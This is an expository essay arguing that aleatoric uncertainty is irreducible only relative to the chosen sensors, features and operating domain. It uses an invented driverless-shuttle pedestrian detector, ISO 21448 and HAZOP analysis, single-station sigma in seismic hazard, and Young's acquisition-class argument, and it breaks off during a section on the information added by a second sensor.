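# Aleatoric uncertainty as relative to sensor choice and operating domain

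## Noise, ignorance, sensors and operating domains

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, either in the thing itself or in the measurements of it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. People who build machine learning systems use the distinction to decide what to do about errors, because more training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Surveys of the field therefore often call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible.

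Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only relative to a chosen sensor and operating domain. The noise in a vehicle's images depends on which camera was chosen, and the images include dark streets because somebody decided that the vehicle should drive at night. Changing the sensor or restricting the conditions can remove uncertainty that no amount of data would reduce. This matters most where an error can injure someone, as in a vehicle that has to recognise people in the road.

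### Two missed pedestrians

A driverless shuttle, invented here as an example with illustrative figures, carries passengers around a business park at up to 25 km/h. A single forward-facing camera sends images to a pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures to draw a box around each person and attach a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the shuttle brakes. It needs about 11.5 metres to stop from top speed, given half a second to react and braking at 3 m/s², which standing passengers can tolerate. Its designers therefore require the detector to report anyone on the path at a distance of at least 15 metres.

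One November evening, the shuttle enters an unlit stretch of path. A man in a dark coat steps off the verge 15 metres ahead, outside the headlamp beam, and the detector misses him. In the recorded image, the pixels that cover him differ from the hedge behind him by less than the random noise in the pixel values, so even an engineer who knows exactly where he stood cannot find him. Suppose the team gathers 100 images that look like this one, and other records show that a person stood in front of the hedge in 30 of them. Nothing in the images distinguishes those 30 from the other 70, so the best available guess is "nobody" every time, which is wrong 30 times in 100. A larger network or a million more pictures from the same camera on the same path would not reduce that error.

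A week later, just after rain, a woman in a long cape crosses under a working street lamp. The image is sharp, and anyone looking at it can see her. The detector again fails to detect her. Its training set includes thousands of people in coats and jackets but none in capes, which hide the outline of the arms and legs. The engineers add 2,000 pictures of people in capes and retrain the network, which then detects her in the same image.

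The man in the dark coat is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, which would remain even if the engineers knew the relation between the given inputs and the answer perfectly. The woman in the cape is a case of epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, which comes from not knowing that relation well enough. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin and a foreign word. Even the best model of a coin flip gives only probabilities for heads and tails. Someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but can look it up in a dictionary.

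The same split applies to failures. Even an ideal model would make noise-driven failures at the same rate from the same inputs, while a better-trained or better-specified model would avoid ignorance-driven ones.

The shuttle's log has the same entry for both nights, a low score and no box, so it does not distinguish them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example of a coin to show that a single probability cannot represent the difference. A gambler who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does one who knows nothing about the coin's bias and averages over every possible bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide at once. It does matter to someone who can refuse, wait or gather information, as the shuttle's engineers can between one night and the next.

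### The noise floor and the frame of analysis

Statistical learning theory has a name for the part of the error that the dark path represents. Write $X$ for the image, $Y$ for the truth about whether a person is there, and $L$ for a loss function, which assigns a cost to each wrong answer. The risk of a predictor $g$ is its average loss over all the cases it could meet:

$$R(g) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(g(X), Y)]$$

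The Bayes risk $R^*$ is the smallest risk that any predictor could have. The white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between a trained model's risk and the Bayes risk, $R(\hat f) - R^*$, the model's excess risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the Bayes risk is the noise floor, the lowest error rate any model could reach from a given set of inputs. For the images of the hedge it is 30%.

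The failure to detect the woman in the cape is part of the excess. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide the ignorance behind it into two parts. Model uncertainty arises when the chosen type of model cannot express the best possible predictor. Approximation uncertainty arises when limited data lead training to a worse predictor than the best one that type of model can express. The failure came mostly from approximation uncertainty, since the same network found the woman once it was trained on the pictures. If the network had been too small to represent people in capes, the failure would still have counted as ignorance, but more data would not have helped.

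Delseny and colleagues point out that computing the risk or the excess risk would require the exact distribution of images and truths, and engineers have only samples from it. A team can therefore estimate the 30% and debate the estimate, but cannot find its exact value in a test report.

The loss function also matters. Delseny and colleagues give the example of pedestrian detection, where a missed pedestrian may be injured and a false alarm causes needless hard braking, yet machine learning usually counts the two errors equally. Suppose a miss adds 10 to the loss and a false alarm adds 1. Over the 100 images of the hedge, answering "nobody" every time now gives a loss of 300, and answering "person" every time gives a loss of 70. The best model therefore brakes every time, including 70 times for a hedge. The new weights replace missed people with false alarms, but the images are no more informative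 than before.

All these numbers hold only within a frame of analysis, which is everything an engineer keeps fixed when classifying uncertainty: the sensors, the features taken from them, the operating domain and the task. The 30% floor applies to detecting a person on an unlit path from a single still image taken by this camera. Changing any of these conditions can move the floor, and can also change some of the uncertainty from noise to ignorance.

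Tests on production cars show how difficult it is to infer the cause of a failure from the result. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports that clothing which makes people conspicuous to drivers may hide them from automatic braking systems, which otherwise cut pedestrian crashes by 27%. The motoring organisation AAA found that results at night varied widely, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. A pass on one car and a failure on another do not establish that the failure came from ignorance, such as a lack of training on reflective strips, because cars differ in their cameras and radars as well as in their software.

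### The operating domain and ISO 21448

The operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work. For the shuttle, it might be the roads of the business park, speeds up to 25 km/h, dry weather or light rain, and the hours between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) counts a vehicle's own speed and sensing capabilities among the conditions, along with place, time and environment, so choosing a camera is part of choosing the domain. When conditions leave the domain, for example because fog comes down, a domain exit occurs, and a driverless shuttle has to notice it and respond by itself.

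The domain also determines how often the detector encounters an obstacle, and so how often it can fail. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a recogniser that fails on one in 1,000 obstacles. It would fail 0.06 times an hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside with one obstacle an hour. The same recogniser therefore fails 60 times as often in the city, even if city images are no harder to read.

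ISO's definition of the domain comes from ISO 21448, its standard on the safety of the intended functionality. An older series, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken cable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, as on the two November evenings, when the camera, the computer and the brakes all worked as their makers intended and the shuttle still failed to brake. ISO notes that the causes the standard covers are relevant to machine learning in particular.

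Two of its terms are needed throughout a hazard analysis. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition activates it. One of ISO's examples is a sensor's limited range. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance that activates the insufficiency. In ISO's example, a car is on a highway when its emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the low accuracy of the car's perception.

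On the dark path, the shuttle's functional insufficiency is the camera's poor sensitivity, and the triggering condition is a person in dark clothing beyond the headlamps. At the crossing, the insufficiency is the detector's low accuracy on an unfamiliar outline, and the triggering condition is the cape. Under ISO's definitions, both are performance insufficiencies. If the designers had never listed capes among the clothing the detector must handle, the shuttle would also have an insufficiency of specification, like ISO's example of a system that cannot process an uncommon road sign because the sign is missing from its specification. ISO's division between performance and specification therefore does not match the division between noise and ignorance, which an analyst has to make separately.

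The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe the standard's goal as reducing the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. "Unknown" here means unknown to the developers. The engineers might know that the training set has no capes in it, and the network would still miss the woman.

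### How guidewords find a failure

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system can cause harm, with a mitigation assigned to each. An established method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which began in the process industries with flows of fluid. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) sets out the procedure. A team divides the system into parts and writes down the design intent of each part, meaning what its properties should be. It then applies a list of guidewords to every property. A guideword is a prompt, such as "no", "late" or "other than", that names a type of deviation from the intent. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each credible deviation.

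The detector's design intent is to report every person on the path at 15 metres or more. Some of IEC's guidewords give the following illustrative deviations.

| Guideword | Meaning in IEC's standard | Deviation for the shuttle's detector |
|---|---|---|
| No | Complete negation of the intent | A person is on the path and the detector reports nobody |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | The detector reports the person at 6 metres |
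| As well as | Qualitative increase | The detector reports the person and also a reflection in a window |
| Part of | Qualitative decrease | The detector reports an adult and misses the child beside her |
| Other than | Complete substitution | The detector labels the person a litter bin |
| Late | Relative to clock time | The report arrives half a second after it should |

At full speed, the last row is as serious as the first, because the shuttle covers about 3.5 metres in half a second, and that is its entire margin. "Reverse" has no credible meaning for this property, and IEC expects some cells to be empty for this reason.

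Both November misses fall in the row for "no". The guideword identifies the deviation but not its cause, which specialised checklists can help find. CV-HAZOP, a checklist for computer vision, applies guidewords to the light source, the medium the light crosses, the object, the observer and the algorithm. It has 1,470 entries, of which *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) keeps 954 as relevant to changes in an image. The cape and the dark coat would both come under the object, so the location of a problem does not show whether it is noise or ignorance. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) redefines the guidewords to search the development process and the network itself, and traces one wrong output to a possible cause in the settings that engineers fix before training.

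The team considers operating conditions when it rates the risk. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies four guidewords to each function of an unmanned depot vehicle and identifies eight hazards. It considers them at speeds below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, and with pedestrian access either restricted or open. The shuttle's top speed, about 15 mph, puts it in the faster class, where the stopping distance exceeds 10 metres. Failing to detect a person is less risky in a fenced yard at walking pace, even if the detector performs no better there.

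### The usual rule

Once an analyst has classified a failure as noise or ignorance, the familiar rule is to tolerate noise, because more training data will not remove it, and to fix ignorance by collecting more data.

In the technical literature on automated vehicles, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, trace aleatoric uncertainty to sensor properties such as range, resolution and noise, and expect more data to remove epistemic uncertainty. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to noisy sensors or a lack of meaningful features and describes it as irreducible. This is reasonable advice for someone who trains models on a fixed dataset, but odd advice for a vehicle designer, who can change the sensors and features.

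The rule handles the cape well. On the dark path, it leaves the operator to choose between missing people and braking for hedges. But the operator could also fit a thermal camera, which responds to body heat, though the detector would then need training on thermal images, which are new to it. Or the operator could install lamps, or end the service at dusk. Arnez and colleagues mention adjusting the operating domain, but as a remedy for ignorance about situations that the training data did not cover. It remains unclear how the rule applies when the sensor and the domain are themselves design choices, and how much noise a team should then still tolerate.

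## Why "irreducible" depends on what is held fixed

Whether the usual rule applies to the dark path depends on what the person applying it can change. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, build this into their definitions. They write for structural engineers, who say "aleatory" where machine learning researchers say "aleatoric". They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller does not. If only one of two engineers could afford a thermal camera, they could classify the uncertainty about the same dark path differently and both be right.

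A definition that depends on which uncertainties an analyst foresees being able to reduce can seem too loose for safety work, because an engineer who has never heard of thermal cameras would call the uncertainty on the dark path aleatory. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the labels as practical, since they show a team which uncertainties in a model it may be able to reduce. They add that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, which matters for a system with several sensors. Still, an "aleatory" entry in a hazard analysis means little unless the analyst also records the frame of analysis.

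### What a second feature changes

Hüllermeier and Waegeman replace the modeller's outlook with an explicit list of what is held fixed, $(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y}, \mathcal{H}, P)$. For the shuttle, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all images the camera could produce, and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible answers, "person" and "nobody". $\mathcal{H}$ contains every function from images to answers that the chosen type of model can express. $P$ is the joint probability distribution of images and answers, so it reflects how often the shuttle meets people in the dark. The sensors and features in the frame of analysis therefore determine $\mathcal{X}$, the task determines $\mathcal{Y}$, and the operating domain shapes $P$.

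One example uses two drawings of the same points, which belong to two classes. In the first, the points lie on a single axis that stands for one feature. The classes overlap in the middle, so a new point that falls there could belong to either. The second drawing adds another feature as a vertical axis, and a line now separates the classes completely. Every point still belongs to the same class as before, and the uncertainty disappeared because the inputs now include a second feature.

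The 100 images of the hedge, where the best guess is wrong 30 times, can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the shuttle also records its position. Of the images, 40 come from a spot beside a bus stop, where a person was present 28 times, and 60 come from elsewhere on the path, where a person was present twice. The best guess is now "person" beside the stop and "nobody" elsewhere. It is wrong 12 times beside the stop and twice elsewhere, so there are 14 errors instead of 30 with the same camera.

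Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding features generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. The team now has to estimate two rates, one from 40 images and one from 60, instead of a single rate from 100. A feature that carries no information about people, such as the shuttle's battery charge, would not reduce the noise but would still give the model more to learn.

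Researchers disagree about whether the model class $\mathcal{H}$ belongs on the list. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) describes two conflicting definitions of aleatoric uncertainty. The first is the risk that the best model of a given type would still have after infinite data, which includes the error a straight line makes on a curved relation. The second covers only the error that no model could remove because the inputs lack the necessary information. A hazard analysis needs the narrower definition, because under the broader one an analyst could call an undersized network's misses irreducible and so excuse a design fault.

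### Two planets

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) apply the idea to whole models. They imagine a universe containing only two planets, each small enough to treat as a point. An astronomer who knows Newton's laws and the planets' starting positions and velocities can calculate their positions at any later time with no uncertainty. A second astronomer ignores the laws and records the planets' positions at many different times. After enough observations, this astronomer knows exactly how likely a planet is to be in any given region of space.

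Under the model built from frequencies, a planet's location at a particular instant is a matter of chance. Gansch and Adee classify this uncertainty as aleatory, which they define as irreducible for a given choice of probabilistic model. More observations would reduce the uncertainty in the estimated probabilities, which they count as epistemic, but under this model no number of observations would determine where the planet will be at noon tomorrow. Both models are legitimate, and Gansch and Adee suggest using the calculated orbits to steer satellites and the frequencies to estimate the chance of a meteor impact.

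The planets example resembles the one with two classes of points because the frequency model discards the inputs that would remove the randomness, namely the time of each observation and the starting state. An astronomer who put them back would face an ordinary learning problem, with a lot to learn but no noise.

Gansch and Adee then add a third, unknown planet, whose pull makes the other two depart from both models. They call this ontological uncertainty, meaning complete ignorance of something relevant. They distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty because engineers need different methods to find it. In the terms used here it is still ignorance, since a better-specified model would predict the motion.

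### How earthquake engineers moved part of the noise

Earthquake engineering provides an example of uncertainty changing category, with figures from before and after the change. A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often shaking at a site, such as a nuclear power plant, will exceed each level of severity. It uses an equation that predicts shaking from an earthquake's magnitude, its distance and a few facts about the site, such as the stiffness of the upper ground. Recorded shaking scatters around the prediction, and engineers measure this scatter by its standard deviation, sigma, in natural logarithms. A sigma of 0.8 means that shaking one standard deviation above the median is about 2.2 times as strong as the median.

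Sigma should describe how shaking varies at one site from one earthquake to the next. But few sites have recordings, and those cover a few decades at most. Engineers therefore calculated sigma from many sites with a few earthquake recordings each, and used the result for a single site over thousands of years. Treating variation across sites as variation over time at one site is called the ergodic assumption.

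Anderson and Brune (1999), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption*, argued that the ergodic assumption cannot be correct. The ground under a site, and the rock between the site and a fault, stay much the same between earthquakes, so soft soil that amplifies the shaking once will do so again. They pointed to precarious rocks near the San Andreas fault in California, boulders balanced so delicately that strong shaking would topple them. The distribution of these rocks suggests that the ergodic assumption overestimates the aleatory part and underestimates the epistemic part.

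Suppose, as an illustration, that one site in ten amplifies shaking enough to topple a balanced rock, and that the area has had 20 large earthquakes since the rocks came to rest. If the amplifying sites changed at random with each earthquake, a rock would survive all 20 with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If the same sites amplified the shaking every time, 90% of the rocks would still be standing. Finding most of the rocks standing would therefore favor the second assumption. Both assumptions give the same 10% chance of toppling in a single earthquake at an unfamiliar site.

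Later work split the scatter into parts. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues, in *Application of Single-Station Sigma and Site-Response Characterization in a Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Analysis*, write the difference between recorded and predicted shaking as the sum of three terms. One is common to all sites in a given earthquake, with standard deviation $\tau$. Another is common to all earthquakes at a given site, with standard deviation $\phi_{S2S}$, and they call it the site term. The remainder has standard deviation $\phi_{ss}$. The traditional sigma includes everything:

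$$\sigma_{\text{ergodic}} = \sqrt{\tau^2 + \phi_{ss}^2 + \phi_{S2S}^2}$$

If the engineers know the site term, or can find it out, they can take it out of the scatter and correct the prediction for it instead. What is left is the single-station sigma:

$$\sigma_{ss} = \sqrt{\tau^2 + \phi_{ss}^2}$$

*Application of Single-Station Sigma Ground Motion Prediction Equations in Practice* (Abrahamson and Hollenback, 2012) lists published values from four studies of peak ground acceleration. Each row below is one study. The third column can be calculated from the first two because standard deviations combine as squares.

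| Ergodic sigma | Single-station sigma | Scatter between sites | Reduction in sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.799 | 0.672 | 0.43 | 16% |
| 0.711 | 0.617 | 0.35 | 13% |
| 0.680 | 0.619 | 0.28 | 9% |
| 0.731 | 0.631 | 0.37 | 14% |

Even modest reductions like these matter a great deal for rare events. If the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve, the larger sigma in the first row gives a chance of about 2 in 1,000 that a given earthquake will shake a site at least ten times as hard as the median prediction. The smaller sigma gives a chance of about 3 in 10,000. Nuclear plants have to withstand shaking of about this rarity, so their engineers care about the second decimal place of sigma.

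Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues set three conditions for using the smaller single-station sigma. The engineer must estimate the site term properly, include the remaining uncertainty about it, and include the uncertainty about the single-station sigma itself. Leaving out the uncertainty about the site term would make the site look safer than the evidence supports. Keeping the larger sigma and adding that uncertainty on top would count it twice.

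With no records from the site, the best estimate of the site term is zero, and its uncertainty is the full $\phi_{S2S}$. Adding this back restores the original total, so relabelling the uncertainty does not change the average hazard, as Abrahamson and Hollenback point out. They still recommend the new method because it shows the value of taking measurements at the site.

An instrument at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, recorded the San Simeon earthquake in 2003 and the Parkfield earthquake in 2004. The two records showed a similar pattern. For shaking at five cycles a second, the site term was −0.18, which means the ground shook about 16% less than the equations predicted. Abrahamson and Hollenback took $\phi_{S2S}$ as 0.30 and divided it by the square root of the number of records, which leaves an uncertainty of $0.30/\sqrt{2} = 0.21$ to add back. (The formula is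 rough, since it gives the same uncertainty for one record as for none.) The estimated hazard fell modestly at that frequency but rose at low frequencies, because the site amplifies slow shaking.

Engineers can learn about a site without earthquake records. South Africa had no recordings of strong shaking when engineers assessed Thyspunt, a possible site for a nuclear plant. They measured how fast shear waves travel through the rock at 29 boreholes, used the results to simulate 100 versions of the ground, and calculated how much each would amplify earthquake shaking. They added an allowance for error in the calculation method, based partly on Japanese sites where instruments had recorded shaking at depth and at the surface. Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues, who describe the project, admit that the final step counts all the uncertainty about amplification as aleatory again, because aleatory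 and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate there.

The uncertainty that remains after such a study can be large. Rodriguez-Marek and Ake, in *Documentation Report for SSHAC Level 2*, tested a procedure at two example sites for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and found that the epistemic uncertainty about how the ground responds was at least as large as the uncertainty about the earthquakes and the equations. The single-station sigma could also be reduced further, because it still includes the effects of the particular path that waves take from a fault to the site, and these also repeat from one earthquake to the next.

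### Is any uncertainty irreducible in itself?

Some theorists, such as the Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, would say that the earthquake engineers did not go far enough, because all uncertainty is ignorance. *Treatment of Uncertainty* strongly defends this view. It is a chapter from a 1997 US National Research Council panel's review of guidelines for earthquake hazard studies, which require analysts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Whether a large earthquake strikes near a plant in the next 50 years depends largely on the present condition of the earth's crust, a definite fact that nobody knows. A long-run frequency of earthquakes is then a sensible substitute for the missing knowledge. The people who wrote the guidelines conceded that the division is "somewhat arbitrary". The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty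 is fundamentally epistemic.

De Finetti's view is hard to refute for coins, earthquakes and pedestrians, but it is of little help to an engineer with a budget. If all uncertainty is ignorance, calling it ignorance doesn't distinguish the case of the man in the dark coat from that of the woman in the cape, and the team still has to decide whether to buy pictures or a sensor.

Radioactive decay is the best counterexample to the view that "irreducible" always depends on what is held fixed. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, accept that a die roll is random only relative to a coarse model, because the roll is deterministic given enough microscopic detail. They reject this account for radioactive decay because, in standard quantum mechanics, the moment at which an atom decays is random by physical law, and no richer model would predict it. They conclude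 that "aleatoric" covers two kinds of noise, one irreducible in practice for a chosen model and the other irreducible in the underlying theory.

Photon noise in a camera is an example of the second sort. The number of photons that land on a pixel during an exposure varies at random around its average. If the average is 9, the standard deviation is 3, or a third of the signal. Studying the hedge or the coat would not let anyone predict the count in the next frame. But the shuttle only needs to detect whether a person is there, and more light makes that easier. A camera that gathered 100 times as much light would count about 900 photons with a standard deviation of 30, or a thirtieth of the signal. Each arrival would be as random as before, but the man would be easier to see. Physics limits what a given amount of light can reveal, but designers can choose a camera that gathers more of it.

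Engineers also have a reason to keep both words that does not depend on quantum theory. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, argues that the two uncertainties have different origins and fundamentally different meanings, and that they usually occur together. For example, engineers use past records to estimate how much the wind on a building varies. More records improve the estimate but do not reduce the variation. Similarly, more data can improve the estimate of the 30% floor on the dark path but cannot lower the floor itself.

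The earthquake case best fits the view that the label is relative to a model. Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization*, attribute aleatory variability mainly to physical behaviour that a model leaves out. A simple model therefore has more aleatory variability and less epistemic uncertainty than a complex one. Their framework divides the uncertainty into six terms so that an analyst counts each part exactly once. The 1997 panel similarly compares two models of earthquakes in the eastern United States. In the first, earthquakes are random events spread over a region. In the second, they come from an unknown number of faults with unknown positions and stresses. The total uncertainty is about the same in both because so little is known about the faults, but much more of it is epistemic in the second model.

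If the choice of model determines whether uncertainty counts as aleatory, the label can look arbitrary. To avoid this, Anderson and Brune proposed an absolute standard, by which only what changes at a place over time is aleatory. Their standard is right for someone deciding about a particular plant. It suits the author of a national building code less well, because the code has to cover thousands of sites that nobody will measure, so differences between sites still count as random variation. Modellers can therefore generally choose their frame, but a particular decision usually narrows the choice. The shuttle's operator is deciding about one vehicle on one set of paths, and can find out which stretches are dark.

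### Reducible by what?

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, challenges the usual rule that epistemic uncertainty is reducible by constructing an uncertainty that is plainly ignorance but that no amount of further training data would reduce. Young starts from a definition and a measure that are both common in deep learning. The definition is that epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data. The measure is the mutual information between the unknown facts and the answer, which is roughly how much the prediction would improve if those facts were known.

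The construction works as follows.

1. Inputs come in two types, 0 and 1. Before anything else happens, a fair coin sets a hidden value $J$ to 0 or 1.
2. For inputs of type 0, every label is a new flip of a fair coin and has nothing to do with $J$.
3. For inputs of type 1, every label equals $J$.
4. All the training data are of type 0, and the model has to predict the label of an input of type 1.

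A million training examples are a million unrelated coin flips, so they leave the model's uncertainty about $J$ unchanged. The measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, because anyone who knew $J$ would predict the label perfectly. This contradicts the definition, which excludes it because more of the same training data never reduces it. Yet one labelled example of type 1 would reveal $J$ and remove the uncertainty completely.

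Young concludes that an uncertainty is reducible only relative to an acquisition class, Young's term for the set of ways in which one may gather more information. The usual definition implicitly takes this class to be more examples from the same source. Once the class is explicit, uncertainty divides into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

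The woman in the cape belongs largely to the last group, because another 2,000 pictures of coats would probably have barely helped the detector find her. "Collect more data" is therefore poor advice even for many failures that come from ignorance.

In a less extreme version of the construction, labels of type 1 match $J$ only 90% of the time. By Young's bounds, ten labelled examples of type 1 remove more than 98% of the epistemic uncertainty, but examples of type 0 remove none, however many there are. If one training example in 10,000 is of type 1, at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after 7,800 examples. A shuttle operator who waits for capes to turn up in ordinary footage would be in a similar position.

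Engineers often train several copies of a network and treat disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance, but Young also shows that this signal can fail in this situation. Young trained groups of eight small networks on the 90% version of the problem, where the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 on the scale used to measure disagreement. Disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The networks agreed because good training had led them all to the same hedged answer, without any knowledge of $J$.

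Many practitioners would reply that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data or other, and that nobody takes the definition so literally. Young answers that this concedes the point, because it makes reducibility relative to the data one may gather. Young adds that people still use the literal reading in practice, for example in systems that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by ordering more samples from the usual source. The practitioners' reply does weaken the example somewhat, since type 0 teaches nothing about type 1, whereas pictures of coats surely teach a network something about capes. Real cases will lie somewhere between these two. Young credits Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, among others, with the idea that the categories are relative. The new part is the proof that the definition and the measure cannot both hold.

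Young's division treats the aleatoric part as what remains uncertain for someone who knows $J$. That part may also be reducible if new inputs can be gathered at the moment of prediction. ICLR Blogposts discusses a chatbot that is unsure what a user wants. No model could do better given the conversation so far, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask a question, and the answer becomes part of its input. A thermal camera on the shuttle would likewise provide new input about the man in the dark coat.

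### Whether the label should change a decision

If the label "aleatory" or "epistemic" depends on the frame, a safety decision that depends on the label would be worrying. The 1997 panel argued that safety decisions often should not depend on it. A rational person will accept the same bet on a coin just before the flip and just after it, while the coin is still covered. The flip changes the uncertainty from aleatory to epistemic, but the odds stay the same.

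The National Academies panel worried that common ways of reporting risk break this principle. In the balanced rocks example, the chance of toppling in the next earthquake is 10%. An analyst who treats amplification as scatter reports a toppling rate of 10% and no uncertainty about it. An analyst who treats amplification as an unknown property of the site reports a 90% chance that the rate is zero and a 10% chance that it is 100%. Both reports have a mean of 10%, but the median is 10% in the first and zero in the second. Hazard studies present such spreads as fractile curves, which show the hazard that the analyst is, say, 50% or 95% sure the true value does not exceed. The panel objected that any decision based on these curves, including the median, depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model, whereas the mean does not depend on that choice.

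Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, tested how much the choice matters. They used a model that predicts the pressure at which a weld in a nuclear reactor's pipework, which may crack with age, would rupture after 60 years. The model's inputs, such as the strength of the metal and the stress left over from welding, are uncertain. The team drew 3,000 sets of values for the epistemic inputs and, for each, 3,000 sets for the aleatory ones, which gave nine million rupture pressures.

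Unwin and colleagues repeated the calculation for eight cases. Seven used the same probability distributions for the inputs and differed only in which inputs were called epistemic. In the eighth, the distributions of two inputs were themselves uncertain. The pooled results were virtually identical across cases. The researchers then averaged over the aleatory inputs and examined the remaining spread, as a cautious regulator might. The pressure that this average exceeds with 95% probability varied by more than 30 megapascals between cases, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. They concluded that insights from separating the two kinds of uncertainty are unlikely to hold when the labels change, and that anyone who wants to keep the distinction needs a more consistent basis for drawing it.

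This was one simplified model of one weld, but a study of leaking pipes found a similar result. University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* compares a calculation that treats the time at which a crack starts as epistemic with one that treats the crack's growth rate as epistemic. The two calculations give the same average probability of a leak but very different upper and lower bounds. The bounds reflect how sensitive the result is to the input the analyst chose to treat as epistemic, so they are not true confidence bounds on the probability of a leak.

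A team that reports only averages would avoid the problem, but the panel found a reason to report more. It cited work by Daniele Veneziano, who showed that the present average is a sufficient basis for a decision only if it will stay the same over the life of the project. If new knowledge may change the average, the decision should allow for that. The panel's example is a plant that meets the regulator's limit when it opens. If a later study raises the estimated hazard above the limit, the owner must pay for expensive strengthening, whereas a lower estimate would bring the owner little gain. This asymmetry favours building in some extra strength at the start. The case for doing so depends on how much of the total uncertainty somebody might resolve during the plant's life, whatever the analyst calls that uncertainty today.

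The panel suggested reporting the average hazard according to each expert, as a rough guide to how far the accepted figure might move. Unlike a fractile curve, these averages are insensitive to the type of model. The panel did not ask analysts to forecast future estimates in detail, which it thought too demanding even for critical facilities.

The shuttle's operator faces the same asymmetry. Suppose the operator is about to order 20 vehicles, and the estimated rate of missed pedestrians at night is just acceptable. Part of that estimate depends on facts the operator will learn over a winter of service, such as how many people use the unlit path and what they wear. If the estimate rises, the operator has to fit thermal cameras to 20 finished vehicles or stop running them after dark, whereas if it falls, the operator saves almost nothing. Random photon arrivals also cause missed pedestrians,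 but engineers already know the size of that effect, so it gives no reason to expect the estimate to change. Learning about the path could well change it, so the operator has reason to leave room for a second camera in the original order.

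## What another sensor does to uncertainty, in formulas and numbers

Whether the shuttle's operator should fill the space left for a second camera depends on how much of the noise the camera would remove. Information theory answers with an exact identity, in which entropy is the measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

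A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. If one of two answers is 80% likely, the entropy is 0.72 bits.

### The information in a second sensor

Let $Y$ be whether a person is on the path, and let $X_1$ be the camera's reading. Some readings leave more doubt about $Y$ than others. The conditional entropy $H(Y|X_1)$ is the average doubt, calculated by averaging the entropy of $Y$ over the possible readings, weighted by how often each occurs. The calculation uses the true probabilities, so it includes only noise, with no ignorance about those probabilities.

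Now add a thermal camera with reading $X_2$. Conditional entropy is also the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that an ideal model gives to the true answer. Subtracting the entropy with two sensors from the entropy with one therefore gives

$$H(Y|X_1) - H(Y|X_1,X_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y|X_1,X_2)}{p(Y|X_1)}\right] = I(Y;X_2|X_1)$$

The quantity on the right is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much, on average, the second reading raises the log probability of the true answer. This is the information about the person that the thermal camera adds to what the first camera provides.

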